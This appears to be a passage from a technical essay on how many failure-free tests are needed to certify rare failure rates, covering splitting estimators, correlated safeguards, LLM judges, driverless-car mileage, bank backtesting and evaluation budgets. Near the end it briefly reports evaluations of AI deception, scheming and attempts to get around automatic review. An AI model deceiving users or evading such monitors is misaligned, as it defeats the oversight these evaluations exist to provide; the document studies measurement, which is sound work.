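| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

Even the best version of splitting made each sample worth only two ordinary ones, and its standard deviation was larger than the probability itself. The toxicity score did worse than ordinary sampling because the opening words of a story are a poor guide to whether it will turn toxic. Splitting saves a lot only when the tester can recognise progress towards the failure early, and nobody may know how to do that for an unfamiliar failure.

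Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. In the three categories they report in most detail, the average estimates were within 14%, 16% and 26% of reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples. But these events had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, and for the two most common categories, estimates from 1,024 ordinary samples would have varied about as much or less.

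The advantage was clearer when the definition of a toxic story was widened after sampling. The old samples still gave estimates within about 14% of the reference, while estimates from two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original definition were about 60% too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to much rarer events, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. In each event, a particular token becomes the model's top prediction on a random input. The method moves 2,000 points through the model's activation space. At each level it keeps the 40% of points closest to producing the token, copies them, and shifts the copies at random according to a distribution fitted to real activations. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

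The study compares the estimates with direct counts from about 4.3 billion inputs for each distribution. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for splitting and for the best earlier method, under two scoring rules.

| Model | Errors in both directions count about equally | Underestimates count more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 against 67.3 | 670 against 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 against 53.7 | 20,500 against 2,017 |
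| 4 layers | 27.6 against 47.0 | 4,547 against 857 |

The second scoring rule is closer to what certification requires, and splitting loses under it because a few of its estimates are far too low. These errors depend heavily on the fitted distribution. In a check of only 12 events on the hardest kind of input, splitting gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 for none of the events when the fitted distribution had very heavy tails, 8% with the study's default, and 92% with a normal distribution. A tester who picks the wrong tail shape can therefore get nearly every answer badly wrong. The study presents the method as a way to estimate risk, not as a formal method of safety certification.

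### Two safeguards that each miss one case in a thousand

Engineers often rely on the same multiplication when they add a second safeguard. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous case in a thousand and fail independently, both miss the same case one time in a million. Without independence, the joint rate can be anything from zero to one in a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises the joint rate to about 11 in a million.

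Independence means the second safeguard catches 99.9% of the cases the first misses, the same share it catches of other cases. Certifying that rate directly at δ = 0.05 takes 2,995 cases that the first safeguard missed, with the second catching all of them. But the first misses only one dangerous case in a thousand, so collecting 2,995 misses takes about three million dangerous cases, as many as testing the two safeguards together.

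Butler and Finelli made the general argument about aircraft control and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators and engineers had set targets such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Certifying the target at δ = 0.05 with no observed failures takes about three times as long as the average wait for one failure.

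Designers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run.

The probability that any two versions fail together can't exceed the system's failure probability, so showing that the system meets its target requires showing that every pair meets it too. Testing the versions separately doesn't measure how often pairs fail together, and testing the pairs takes as long as testing the whole system.

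In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, over 300 times higher, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure, and the engineers might take that result as evidence of independence.

Experiments at ordinary failure rates give little reason to assume that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason is that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, or follow the same error in the specification. Butler and Finelli add that even a result supporting independence would not have been enough,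 because a model that works at a failure rate of one in a thousand may not work at one in a billion. They accept independence for physical faults in hardware with separate power supplies and good isolation, where the justification comes from physics rather than test counts.

### Bounds that do not assume independence

Tests of separate parts can still support a valid certificate without independence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, consider a system whose parts have all passed their tests. They list every minimal set of parts whose joint failure would bring the system down, and add up the tests within each set. If the smallest total is N_min, the system's failure probability is at most

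ln(1/δ)/N_min.

In the worst case, the parts in the least-tested set all fail on the same inputs and the other parts never fail. Each test of a part in that set has the same chance of revealing the fault as a test of the whole system, while tests of the other parts cannot reveal it. The table shows the result for 3,000 clean tests at δ = 0.05.

| System | Tests per part | Tests that count | Upper limit |
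|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only if both of two parts fail | any division | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, identical software | any division | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, different software | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, different software | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 0.0150 |
| Fails if any of three parts fails | 1,000 each | 1,000 | 0.0030 |

The bound on the number of tests is the same whether the two safeguards are tested separately or the whole system is tested at once. The tester can certify a failure rate of one in a million with three million tests, divided between the two safeguards in any way.

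Different software may well make a system safer in practice, but the third row reflects how it can make shared faults harder to detect. If two of the three versions share a fault that the third lacks, a third of the tests can't reveal it, whereas with identical software every test of any part can reveal a shared fault. Testing the complete system 3,000 times would give the same limit of 0.0010 whether the software is identical or different.

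The bound is useful when testers can't access the complete system. At Sizewell B, engineers tested only one of the four divisions that vote on whether to shut down the reactor. They used 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the minimum of 4,603 needed to support a claim of one failure in a thousand at δ = 0.01.

When a system has an irregular structure, some ways of dividing the tests among its parts are much better than others. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*, use linear programming to find the best division. In a five-part example with 20,003 tests, 6,667 count toward the reliability claim under their earlier rule and 8,001 under the new method. The new method gives about 40% of the tests to the one part that can bring the system down alone, and none to another part.

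An assessor might assume neither full independence nor the worst case, but be fairly confident that two parts fail together no more often than independence implies. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, study how such a belief affects the bound on the joint failure rate. Suppose two safeguards are known to miss one case in a thousand each, and the assessor holds this belief with 90% confidence. The joint rate is then at most one in a million with probability 0.9 and at most one in a thousand otherwise, so its average is up to about one in 10,000. To lower that average to two in a million, the assessor would have to be 99.9% confident.

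## How dependence, changed conditions and missed failures raise the count

The counts so far assume that tests are independent, that test conditions match those of use, and that the tester notices every failure. Ladkin (2015) warns in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the standard formulas apply to software only if such conditions hold rigorously. At a tail level of one in a million, departures from these assumptions that are too small to notice can multiply the count or make certification impossible.

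### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose a tester builds a million prompts from a thousand templates, with a thousand variations of each. If the template alone determines whether the model fails, all the variations of a template give the same result, and the tester has effectively run a thousand independent tests. If the model never fails, the tester can then certify only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand, instead of three in a million.

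Usually the variations are only partly alike. The design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, measures the loss of information. For groups of m tests it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Dividing n by D gives the effective number of tests. The table uses groups of a thousand and δ = 0.05.

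| Correlation ρ | Design effect D | Effective tests in a million prompts | Clean prompts needed at α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 million |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 500,250 | 6.0 million |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 90,992 | 33 million |
| 0.1 | 100.9 | 9,911 | 302 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 billion |

Kaur calls substituting n/D into formulas for independent tests a heuristic, because D describes variance. But when failures are rare and none are observed, the heuristic is conservative. If X is the number of failures in a group, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the chance of at least one failure is at least E[X]²/E[X²], or about mα/D. With n/m independent groups, an unsafe system passes with probability at most about e^(−nα/D), so D ln(1/δ)/α clean tests are enough. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. Under that model, the million prompts would count as about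 43,000 effective tests at ρ = 0.1, but this figure depends on assuming a particular spread of failure rates across templates.

Measured design effects vary widely. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test 3.05 times larger, a design effect of about 9. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.258, making them equivalent to 407 independent answers. Even very small correlations matter when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation of 0.001 nearly doubled the required number of questions, and the design effect for one pair was 31.5.

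All these correlations come from common outcomes. A record without failures can't show how failures cluster, so the tester must assume a value of ρ or write more templates. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

### Failures that come in runs

Tests can also depend on one another through time, for example when one failure leaves corrupted data in memory. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model in which a failure follows another failure with probability c. If the overall failure rate p is small, n tests in a row are clean with probability of about (1 − (1 − c)p)^n. The required count becomes

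n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ((1 − c)α),

or 30 million tests at c = 0.9. If c = 1, every test in the series has the same result, and a clean series has probability 1 − p however long it is.

The same paper shows that more clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% prior probability to positively correlated results and takes the worst case consistent with that belief. Confidence rises as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long clean record is more likely if the tests are too easy, or if the checker misses failures, than if the system has a small but positive failure rate. The result assumes that the assessor gives no prior probability to the system being perfect. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much milder if the assessor does.

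Engineers can sometimes remove this dependence by design. Ladkin gives the example of nuclear protection systems that return to a fixed initial state after each demand. But an operating system keeps its internal state between tasks, so a hundred million failure-free hours don't amount to a hundred million independent tests.

When dependence can't be removed but fades quickly, the required sample count rises less. Mulumudi and colleagues study data in which the dependence between observations k steps apart falls exponentially in k. They state upper and lower bounds on the error in choosing a system by its CVaR, and in both, n/log n replaces the sample size n. If we use natural logarithms and ignore constants, about 53 million dependent tests would give the same bounds as three million independent ones.

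Their proof of the lower bound has a gap. It assumes that the tester sees only n/log n independent observations, which doesn't rule out a better method that uses all n. For certification, an example gives a similar result. Suppose failures come in runs of 14 consecutive tests, the runs start independently, and the overall failure rate is just above one in a million. Tests 14 or more steps apart are then independent, and the dependence at shorter distances is at most about two in a million because runs are rare. The example therefore satisfies a limit of e^(−k) on the dependence between tests k steps apart. But runs start only a fourteenth as often as isolated failures would occur at the same failure rate, so certifying from a clean record takes about 42 million tests. Rarer failures can come in longer runs without breaking the limit, which produces the logarithmic factor.

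### When use differs from the tests

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the input distributions in testing and in use are at distance η, a failure rate certified to be at most α in testing is certified only to be at most α + η in use. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because all the extra probability may fall on inputs that cause failures.

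To keep the failure rate in use below 2α, η must be below α, so at α = 10⁻⁶ the two distributions must agree to within one part in a million. The change can also raise CVaR by ηB/α for losses up to B, so with B = 1 and the same α, a shift of one part in ten million can use up the tolerance of 0.1.

Checking such agreement by sampling takes many samples. To rule out a new kind of input that makes up one in a million uses, a tester needs the usual three million samples and must also recognise the new kind when it appears. A tester who has three million inputs from real use would do better to run the system on them.

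Ladkin describes how one overlooked input can invalidate a certificate. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of input values, and then stops performing its normal function. The supplier's records contain no such input, and the customer may not know that it exists. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs otherwise match. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

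For language models, the differences are much larger than one part in a million. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A limit on the ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests is more useful than a limit on total variation. If this ratio is at most W for every input, a certificate needs at most W times as many clean tests, by the same argument as for importance sampling. The tester has to justify the value of W, which is infinite if any input that occurs in use could never occur in the tests.

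### When the system itself changes

A certificate covers the system as tested. For a language model service, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes in that system the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the routing between models and several other settings. The paper recommends stating in every reliability claim which version it covers and which changes call for a new assessment.

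Old evidence can still apply after a system changes if an argument connects it to the new system. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss such arguments for products that have a service record and move to a new environment. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a formal procedure for finding which claims the old evidence still supports after a change.

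Suppose a proof shows that a software patch can affect behaviour in only one use in a thousand. The old certificate still limits failures in the unaffected uses to one in a million. Another 2,995 failure-free tests of the affected uses limit their contribution to one in a million as well. Together, the two sets of tests certify a failure rate of at most two in a million, with at most a 10% chance of error. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so a developer will rarely have a comparable proof.

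### Failures that the judge misses

Three million outputs are too many for people to read, so testers often use another language model as a judge. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, a system that fails at rate α produces detected failures at rate sα. The clean-record count rises to

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (sα),

which is 6 million at s = 0.5 and 30 million at s = 0.1.

The tester needs a valid lower limit on s. If the judge flags 59 out of 59 known failures, s is at least 0.95 at 95% confidence, provided those failures are a random sample of the ones that occur in use. But a tester trying to certify a rate of one in a million has usually seen few or no real failures. Artificial examples show how well the judge flags familiar kinds of failure, but if it always misses some other kind, running more tests with the same judge will not reveal that kind.

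Asking the same judge about one answer repeatedly adds less information than the number of verdicts suggests, because the verdicts are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty verdicts give about as much information as two independent ones.

### False alarms

A judge also flags some harmless outputs. If it does this once in a thousand tests, three million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms, while a system at the one-in-a-million limit produces about three real failures. Even a system that never fails would almost certainly have some outputs flagged.

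Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of error statistically. If f is the false-alarm rate, a system that fails at rate α has a flagging rate of

f + (s − f)α.

The test estimates s and f from a small set of human labels, then certifies the system if the judge flags clearly fewer outputs than this. One simulation uses a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts.

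At a failure rate of one in a million, the correction is impractical for an ordinary judge. With f = 0.001 and s = 0.9, a system at the limit has a flagging rate of 0.0010009, against 0.001 for one that never fails. By the two-point inequality, telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 6.6 billion verdicts, even if the tester knows f and s exactly. Estimating f to within the difference between the two rates would take more than a billion human labels. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

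Having people review every alarm takes far less work. At five minutes each, 3,000 alarms take about 250 hours. Correct reviews remove the false alarms, and the number of samples needed returns to ln(1/δ)/(sα). Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real failure, so s has to account for those misses. At α = 10⁻⁹, the same judge would produce three million alarms to review.

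### Losses that nobody observes

Sometimes the loss is missing for part of the population. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital may lose track of patients who go elsewhere. If a share h of outcomes is hidden and no assumption restricts them, certifying a failure rate of at most α among the observed cases guarantees only a rate of at most α + h overall. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce h.

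*Hidden Tails* gives an example with CVaR over the worst half of cases. A bank knows the outcomes for a quarter of applicants, and half of those are defaults. One model always predicts repayment and another always predicts default, and each wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Their observed losses have the same distribution. If all the hidden applicants would repay, the first model's CVaR is 0.25 and the second's is 1. If they would all default, the values swap. Even unlimited records from the same process can't show which model is better.

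The paper's remedy is to assume that the odds of an outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and observed cases that look alike. For rare failures, the hidden rate is then at most about Γ times the observed rate. If half of every kind of case is hidden and Γ = 3, the overall rate can be twice the observed rate, so certification needs six million failure-free observed cases instead of three million. Γ can't be estimated from the historical records, so it has to come from knowledge of the field or from recovered outcomes.

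In simulations at a tail level of 0.25, raising the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 narrowed the average certified range for the CVaR from 0.614 to 0.147, but no amount of data could narrow it below 0.095. Another experiment hid about 55% of known loan outcomes in 20 different ways. An analysis that treated hidden and observed cases alike ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. With the correct Γ and a tail level of 0.05, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided.

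Recovering hidden outcomes helps most where the range of possible outcomes is wide and the outcome strongly affects the tail loss. In the loan experiment, recovering the 16% of hidden outcomes that ranked highest on these two factors combined removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, while recovering a random 16% removed only 16%.

### Fixing a system until it passes

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses. Three million tests reveal about 30 failures, and the developer adds a special rule for each failing input. The repaired system passes the same tests, but it may still fail almost as often on new inputs. The certificate is void because this unsafe system now passes with probability close to 1 instead of at most δ.

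A fresh sample restores the guarantee. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) uses the formula for the number of failure-free runs needed to check that a known bug is gone, and recommends finding a test that triggers the bug more often. Raising the failure rate from 1% to 30% per run cuts the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from about 460 to 13. However, passing such a test provides no evidence about other bugs, which a certificate must also cover.

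Even with fresh samples for each test, the chance of passing an unsafe version grows if the developer can keep trying. If ten successive versions all have failure rates just above the limit and each faces a new test at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Dividing δ equally among the versions, as for the hundred control programs earlier, raises the count from 3.0 to 5.3 million tests per version. If the number of versions isn't known in advance, the jth can be tested at level δ/(j(j + 1)), because these levels add up to at most δ. The first version then needs 3.7 million tests and the tenth 7.7 million.

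One hidden set of 5.3 million tests can serve all ten versions if the developer learns only that a version has failed and testing stops at the first pass. Until then, the developer's choices depend only on the fact that each earlier version failed, so the tests can't influence the design of the next version.

This no longer holds once the developer sees a failing input. If the developer then makes a repair and reuses all the other tests, any of the n tests could have been the one that guided the repair, so the correction divides δ by n. The count becomes (ln n + ln(1/δ))/α, or about 20 million tests, while a fresh sample for the repaired version takes three million.

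## How many tests real systems can supply

The sample counts so far do not specify what one test is. A failure rate of one in a million means something different per message, per task, per hour or per mile, so a test series long enough to certify one of these rates may be far too short for another.

### Converting between units

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of small units in each large unit gives the rate per large unit. The table starts from a rate of one in a million and uses illustrative conversion factors.

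| One in a million per | Assumed conversion | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mile | 25 miles per hour | One in 40,000 hours |
| Mile | 10 miles per taxi ride | One in 100,000 rides |
| Model call | 200 calls per agent task | Up to one in 5,000 tasks |
| Message | 10 messages a day | Up to one user in 274 each year |

The last two rates are upper limits because one task or user may account for several failures. The ten miles per ride must include empty driving, since a car without a passenger can still hit someone. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

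Converting evidence between calls and tasks is harder than converting failure rates. Suppose an agent makes three million calls over 15,000 tasks without a failure. Those tasks certify that at most one task in 5,000 fails. If a failure would affect all 200 calls in a task, the certified limit per call is also one in 5,000.

The required α depends on how many units the system will handle. Yang and colleagues point out that with more than a billion users running agents, even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures. If each of a billion users runs one task a day, a limit of one in a million per task still permits a thousand failures a day.

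### Hours and demands in industrial control

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions in electronic control systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each level limits the probability of failure per hour for functions that run continuously, and per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. Ladkin tabulates the failure-free records needed to demonstrate these limits. The table gives them for δ = 0.05, with the time a single unit would take to accumulate the hours.

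| Level | Limit per hour | Clean hours | Years for one unit | Limit per demand | Clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 10⁻² | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

A thousand identical units would take three and a half years to collect the hours needed for level 3, and 34 years for level 4.

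The limits per hour and per demand can describe almost the same risk. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year and the shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands, it fails about once in 88 million hours of operation, close to the hourly limit for level 4. But simulating 30,000 demands of ten minutes each takes only 5,000 hours, or seven months. The tester can skip the hours between demands because of an engineering argument that a fault in the shutdown system does no harm during them. That argument doesn't apply to continuous control, so the tester can't skip any hours there.

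Few developers try to collect these records for software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) explain in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the standard recommends software development methods but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability. They know of very few cases in which a developer has demonstrated this to an assessor's satisfaction, although they think it should be routine.

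They also describe a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at level 3. That is more than twice the number of hours required even for δ = 0.01. As the previous section noted, these hours aren't independent tests, but counting whole runs between restarts doesn't by itself weaken the claim. If the system restarts once a month, the logs contain about 139,000 clean runs, enough to certify a failure rate of at most one in 46,000 runs, or about three in 100 million hours.

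The main obstacle is that future inputs must follow the same distribution as the logged ones. Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how a client could demonstrate this, since almost every month-long sequence of inputs will have occurred only once. They ask for too much in wanting the same sequences to recur, because the mathematics requires only that past and future sequences come from the same distribution. But the client can hardly check even that from a record in which almost no sequence repeats.

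### The miles needed for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the American rates for 2013 as the benchmark and asked three questions, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
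| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first mileage for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. The last row uses a normal approximation, but a better method wouldn't change the conclusion, because the two-point inequality implies that any method with the same error probabilities needs at least 8.1 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths.

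A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If a car's death rate is 80% below the benchmark, the minimum falls to 366 million miles. A practical plan would be to drive 578 million miles and allow up to two deaths, a test that such a car would pass 87% of the time.

Fleet size matters just as much. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks a distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years, and expected widespread deployment to be "the true test".

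The car industry uses the same formula. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 sets the test distance at ln(1/δ) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. If such behaviour occurs, the developer can't simply extend the test and, depending on the severity, must change the system and start a new test. At δ = 0.05, a car that behaves hazardously at half the acceptable rate would have to start again 78% of the time.

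### What 271 million driverless miles support

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required to certify the death rate. Even with no deaths, this distance would certify only that the rate is at most 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the benchmark of 1.09. The limit would rise to 1.75 with one death and 2.32 with two. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

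The mileage is more than enough for less severe outcomes. The crash counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the upper limits are exact Poisson limits at δ = 0.05. All rates are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Upper limit | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
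| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |

If the miles behave like independent tests, this record certifies fewer than one injury crash per million miles and a serious-crash rate about a seventh of the human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

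The human benchmark is uncertain, as Kalra and Paddock stressed. Waymo shows that sampling error in the benchmark hardly matters once it rests on more than 100 million human miles, because nearly all the random error then comes from the smaller fleet. Unreported crashes add uncertainty too, so the benchmark for any injury includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers don't report to the police. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.6, still far above Waymo's upper limit. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and classifies a crash as unknown if it can't obtain one. More than 40 of these unknown crashes would have to involve serious injuries before Waymo's upper limit reached the human benchmark.

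A driverless fleet's crash rate is best compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, since each of the fleet's crashes usually involves only one of its own cars. Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second.

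### Which car the miles describe

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that the cars and their software keep changing. The pooled record describes the average of all the versions, weighted by the miles each one drove, and a newer version may be better or worse than that average.

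Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles with no serious injuries. That record alone certifies a serious-injury rate of at most 0.15 per million miles, which is below the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths, the same distance without a death would certify a rate of at most 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the benchmark. Waymo responds that it evaluates every new version before release with a range of other methods, and that the road record confirms that this process works. This argument relies on the quality of the development process, which Littlewood considers weak support for claims about very rare failures.

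The record also covers only some kinds of road and some kinds of failure. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven less. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. It also cited an incident in which a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so neither incident would count as a crash. A regulator worried about construction zones would need to know how often the cars encounter one and how often they respond correctly.

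### A year of trading days

Banks have much less data than taxi companies. A trading year has about 250 days, so a correct daily value-at-risk at α = 0.01 should produce two or three exceedances a year. Even a year with no exceedances certifies only that the exceedance probability is at most 1.2% at δ = 0.05. Certifying α = 0.01 requires 299 days without an exceedance.

Under the Basel Committee's backtesting rules, a bank compares its past risk forecasts with its actual losses and incurs no penalty if losses exceed the forecast on at most four of 250 days. A bank with a correct model stays within this limit 89% of the time, but a bank whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should still does so 44% of the time. The rule can therefore catch very bad models, but it is much too weak to certify good ones.

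Newer Basel rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall at α = 0.025, which is the average loss over about the six worst trading days of a year. If losses in the tail follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the true value is 4.7, and an estimate from one year of data has a standard error of about 12% of the true value. Estimating it to within 5%, with 95% probability, takes about 5,500 trading days, or 22 years. Heavier tails require more data, and a bank's portfolio and the markets are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

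Certifying a tail level of one in a million days would require a clean record lasting 12,000 years. Adding desks or banks helps less than it appears to, because a crisis hits many of them on the same day.

### The size of language model evaluations

Developers can run a language model far more often than a bank can observe a trading day, but their published evaluations are still small for this purpose. Reichherzer and colleagues give three examples. The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with its o1 model describes a monitor for deception that flagged 0.17% of the answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. A study of scheming found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini. The 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a share of 0.0% and no attempts to get around the system's automatic review.

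| Record | Upper limit at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 2,800 runs, no failures | One in 935 |
| 100,000 runs, 170 flagged | One in 518 |
| 100,000 runs, no failures | One in 33,400 |
| 2,995,731 runs, no failures | One in a million |

The second row bounds the rate at which the monitor flags answers, which differs from the rate of deception if the monitor makes mistakes. The first and third rows assume that the judge misses nothing and that the runs are independent draws from real use, which synthetic prompts rarely are.

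A rate of 0.0% can't be turned into an upper limit without the number of runs. If a card rounds to one decimal place, 0.0% could mean as many as 49 failures in 100,000 runs, unless the card also states that there were no failures.

The largest of these evaluations would need 30 times as many tests, with no failures, to reach one in a million. The study with 2,800 runs would need about 1,070 times as many. When each test is a short answer to a single prompt, the constraint is mainly budget.

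### The price of three million agent runs

An agent that works for an hour, calls other software and needs its own test environment costs much more per run. The table shows the required number of runs multiplied by three assumed costs per run.

| Plan at δ = 0.05 | $1 per run | $10 per run | $100 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, α = 10⁻⁴ | $30,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Clean record, α = 10⁻⁶ | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million |
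| 90% chance of passing at a true rate of α/2, α = 10⁻⁶ | $25.5 million | $255 million | $2.55 billion |
| Clean record, α = 10⁻⁹ | $3 billion | $30 billion | $300 billion |

Running time is less of a constraint. If each run lasts an hour, 10,000 copies running in parallel finish three million runs in 12.5 days. Checking the results may take longer, because people spending fifteen minutes on each run would need 750,000 hours, or about 400 person-years of work.

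Large companies could afford $30 million for one important certificate. One set of runs can test for a hundred kinds of failure if the developer divides δ among them, which raises the price to about $76 million. But the developer has to pay again for each new version of the model, unless it can show limits on what the update could have changed. At α = 10⁻⁹, even one certificate is too expensive for almost anyone.

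### How quickly real use reaches the count

A chat service that handles a billion messages a day reaches three million in a little over four minutes. If volume were all that mattered, the largest services could certify a failure rate of one in a million messages within minutes, and one in a billion in three days.

This evidence arrives only after release, though, and mostly lacks reliable labels. The service's operators know that it sent a billion replies, but not how many were harmful. One remedy is to carefully check a random sample of real messages, which also avoids the mismatch between test prompts and actual use. At one minute per message, people would need 50,000 hours to check three million.

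Relying on user complaints is a less expensive way to detect failures. If users report one failure in a hundred, the provider needs 300 million messages without a complaint to certify a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the service handles that many in about seven hours. Such a large service can therefore tolerate a very low reporting rate, as long as the provider can establish a lower limit on it. For failures that users don't notice, such as subtle security flaws in code, that limit may be zero, in which case no number of messages without complaints can certify the failure rate.

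The table compares how long different systems would take to collect 2,995,731 labelled uses without a failure. Waymo's volume is the half a million rides a week that Sataua reports, and the other volumes are assumptions.

| System | Labelled uses | Time to certify one in a million per use |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service that checks a random sample | 100,000 a day | 30 days |
| Waymo's taxis | 500,000 rides a week | 6 weeks |
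| Agent service that reviews selected tasks | 1,000 a day | 8 years |
| Surgical system in ten hospitals | 200 operations a day | 41 years |
| Emergency shutdown in 1,000 plants | 1,000 demands a year | 3,000 years |

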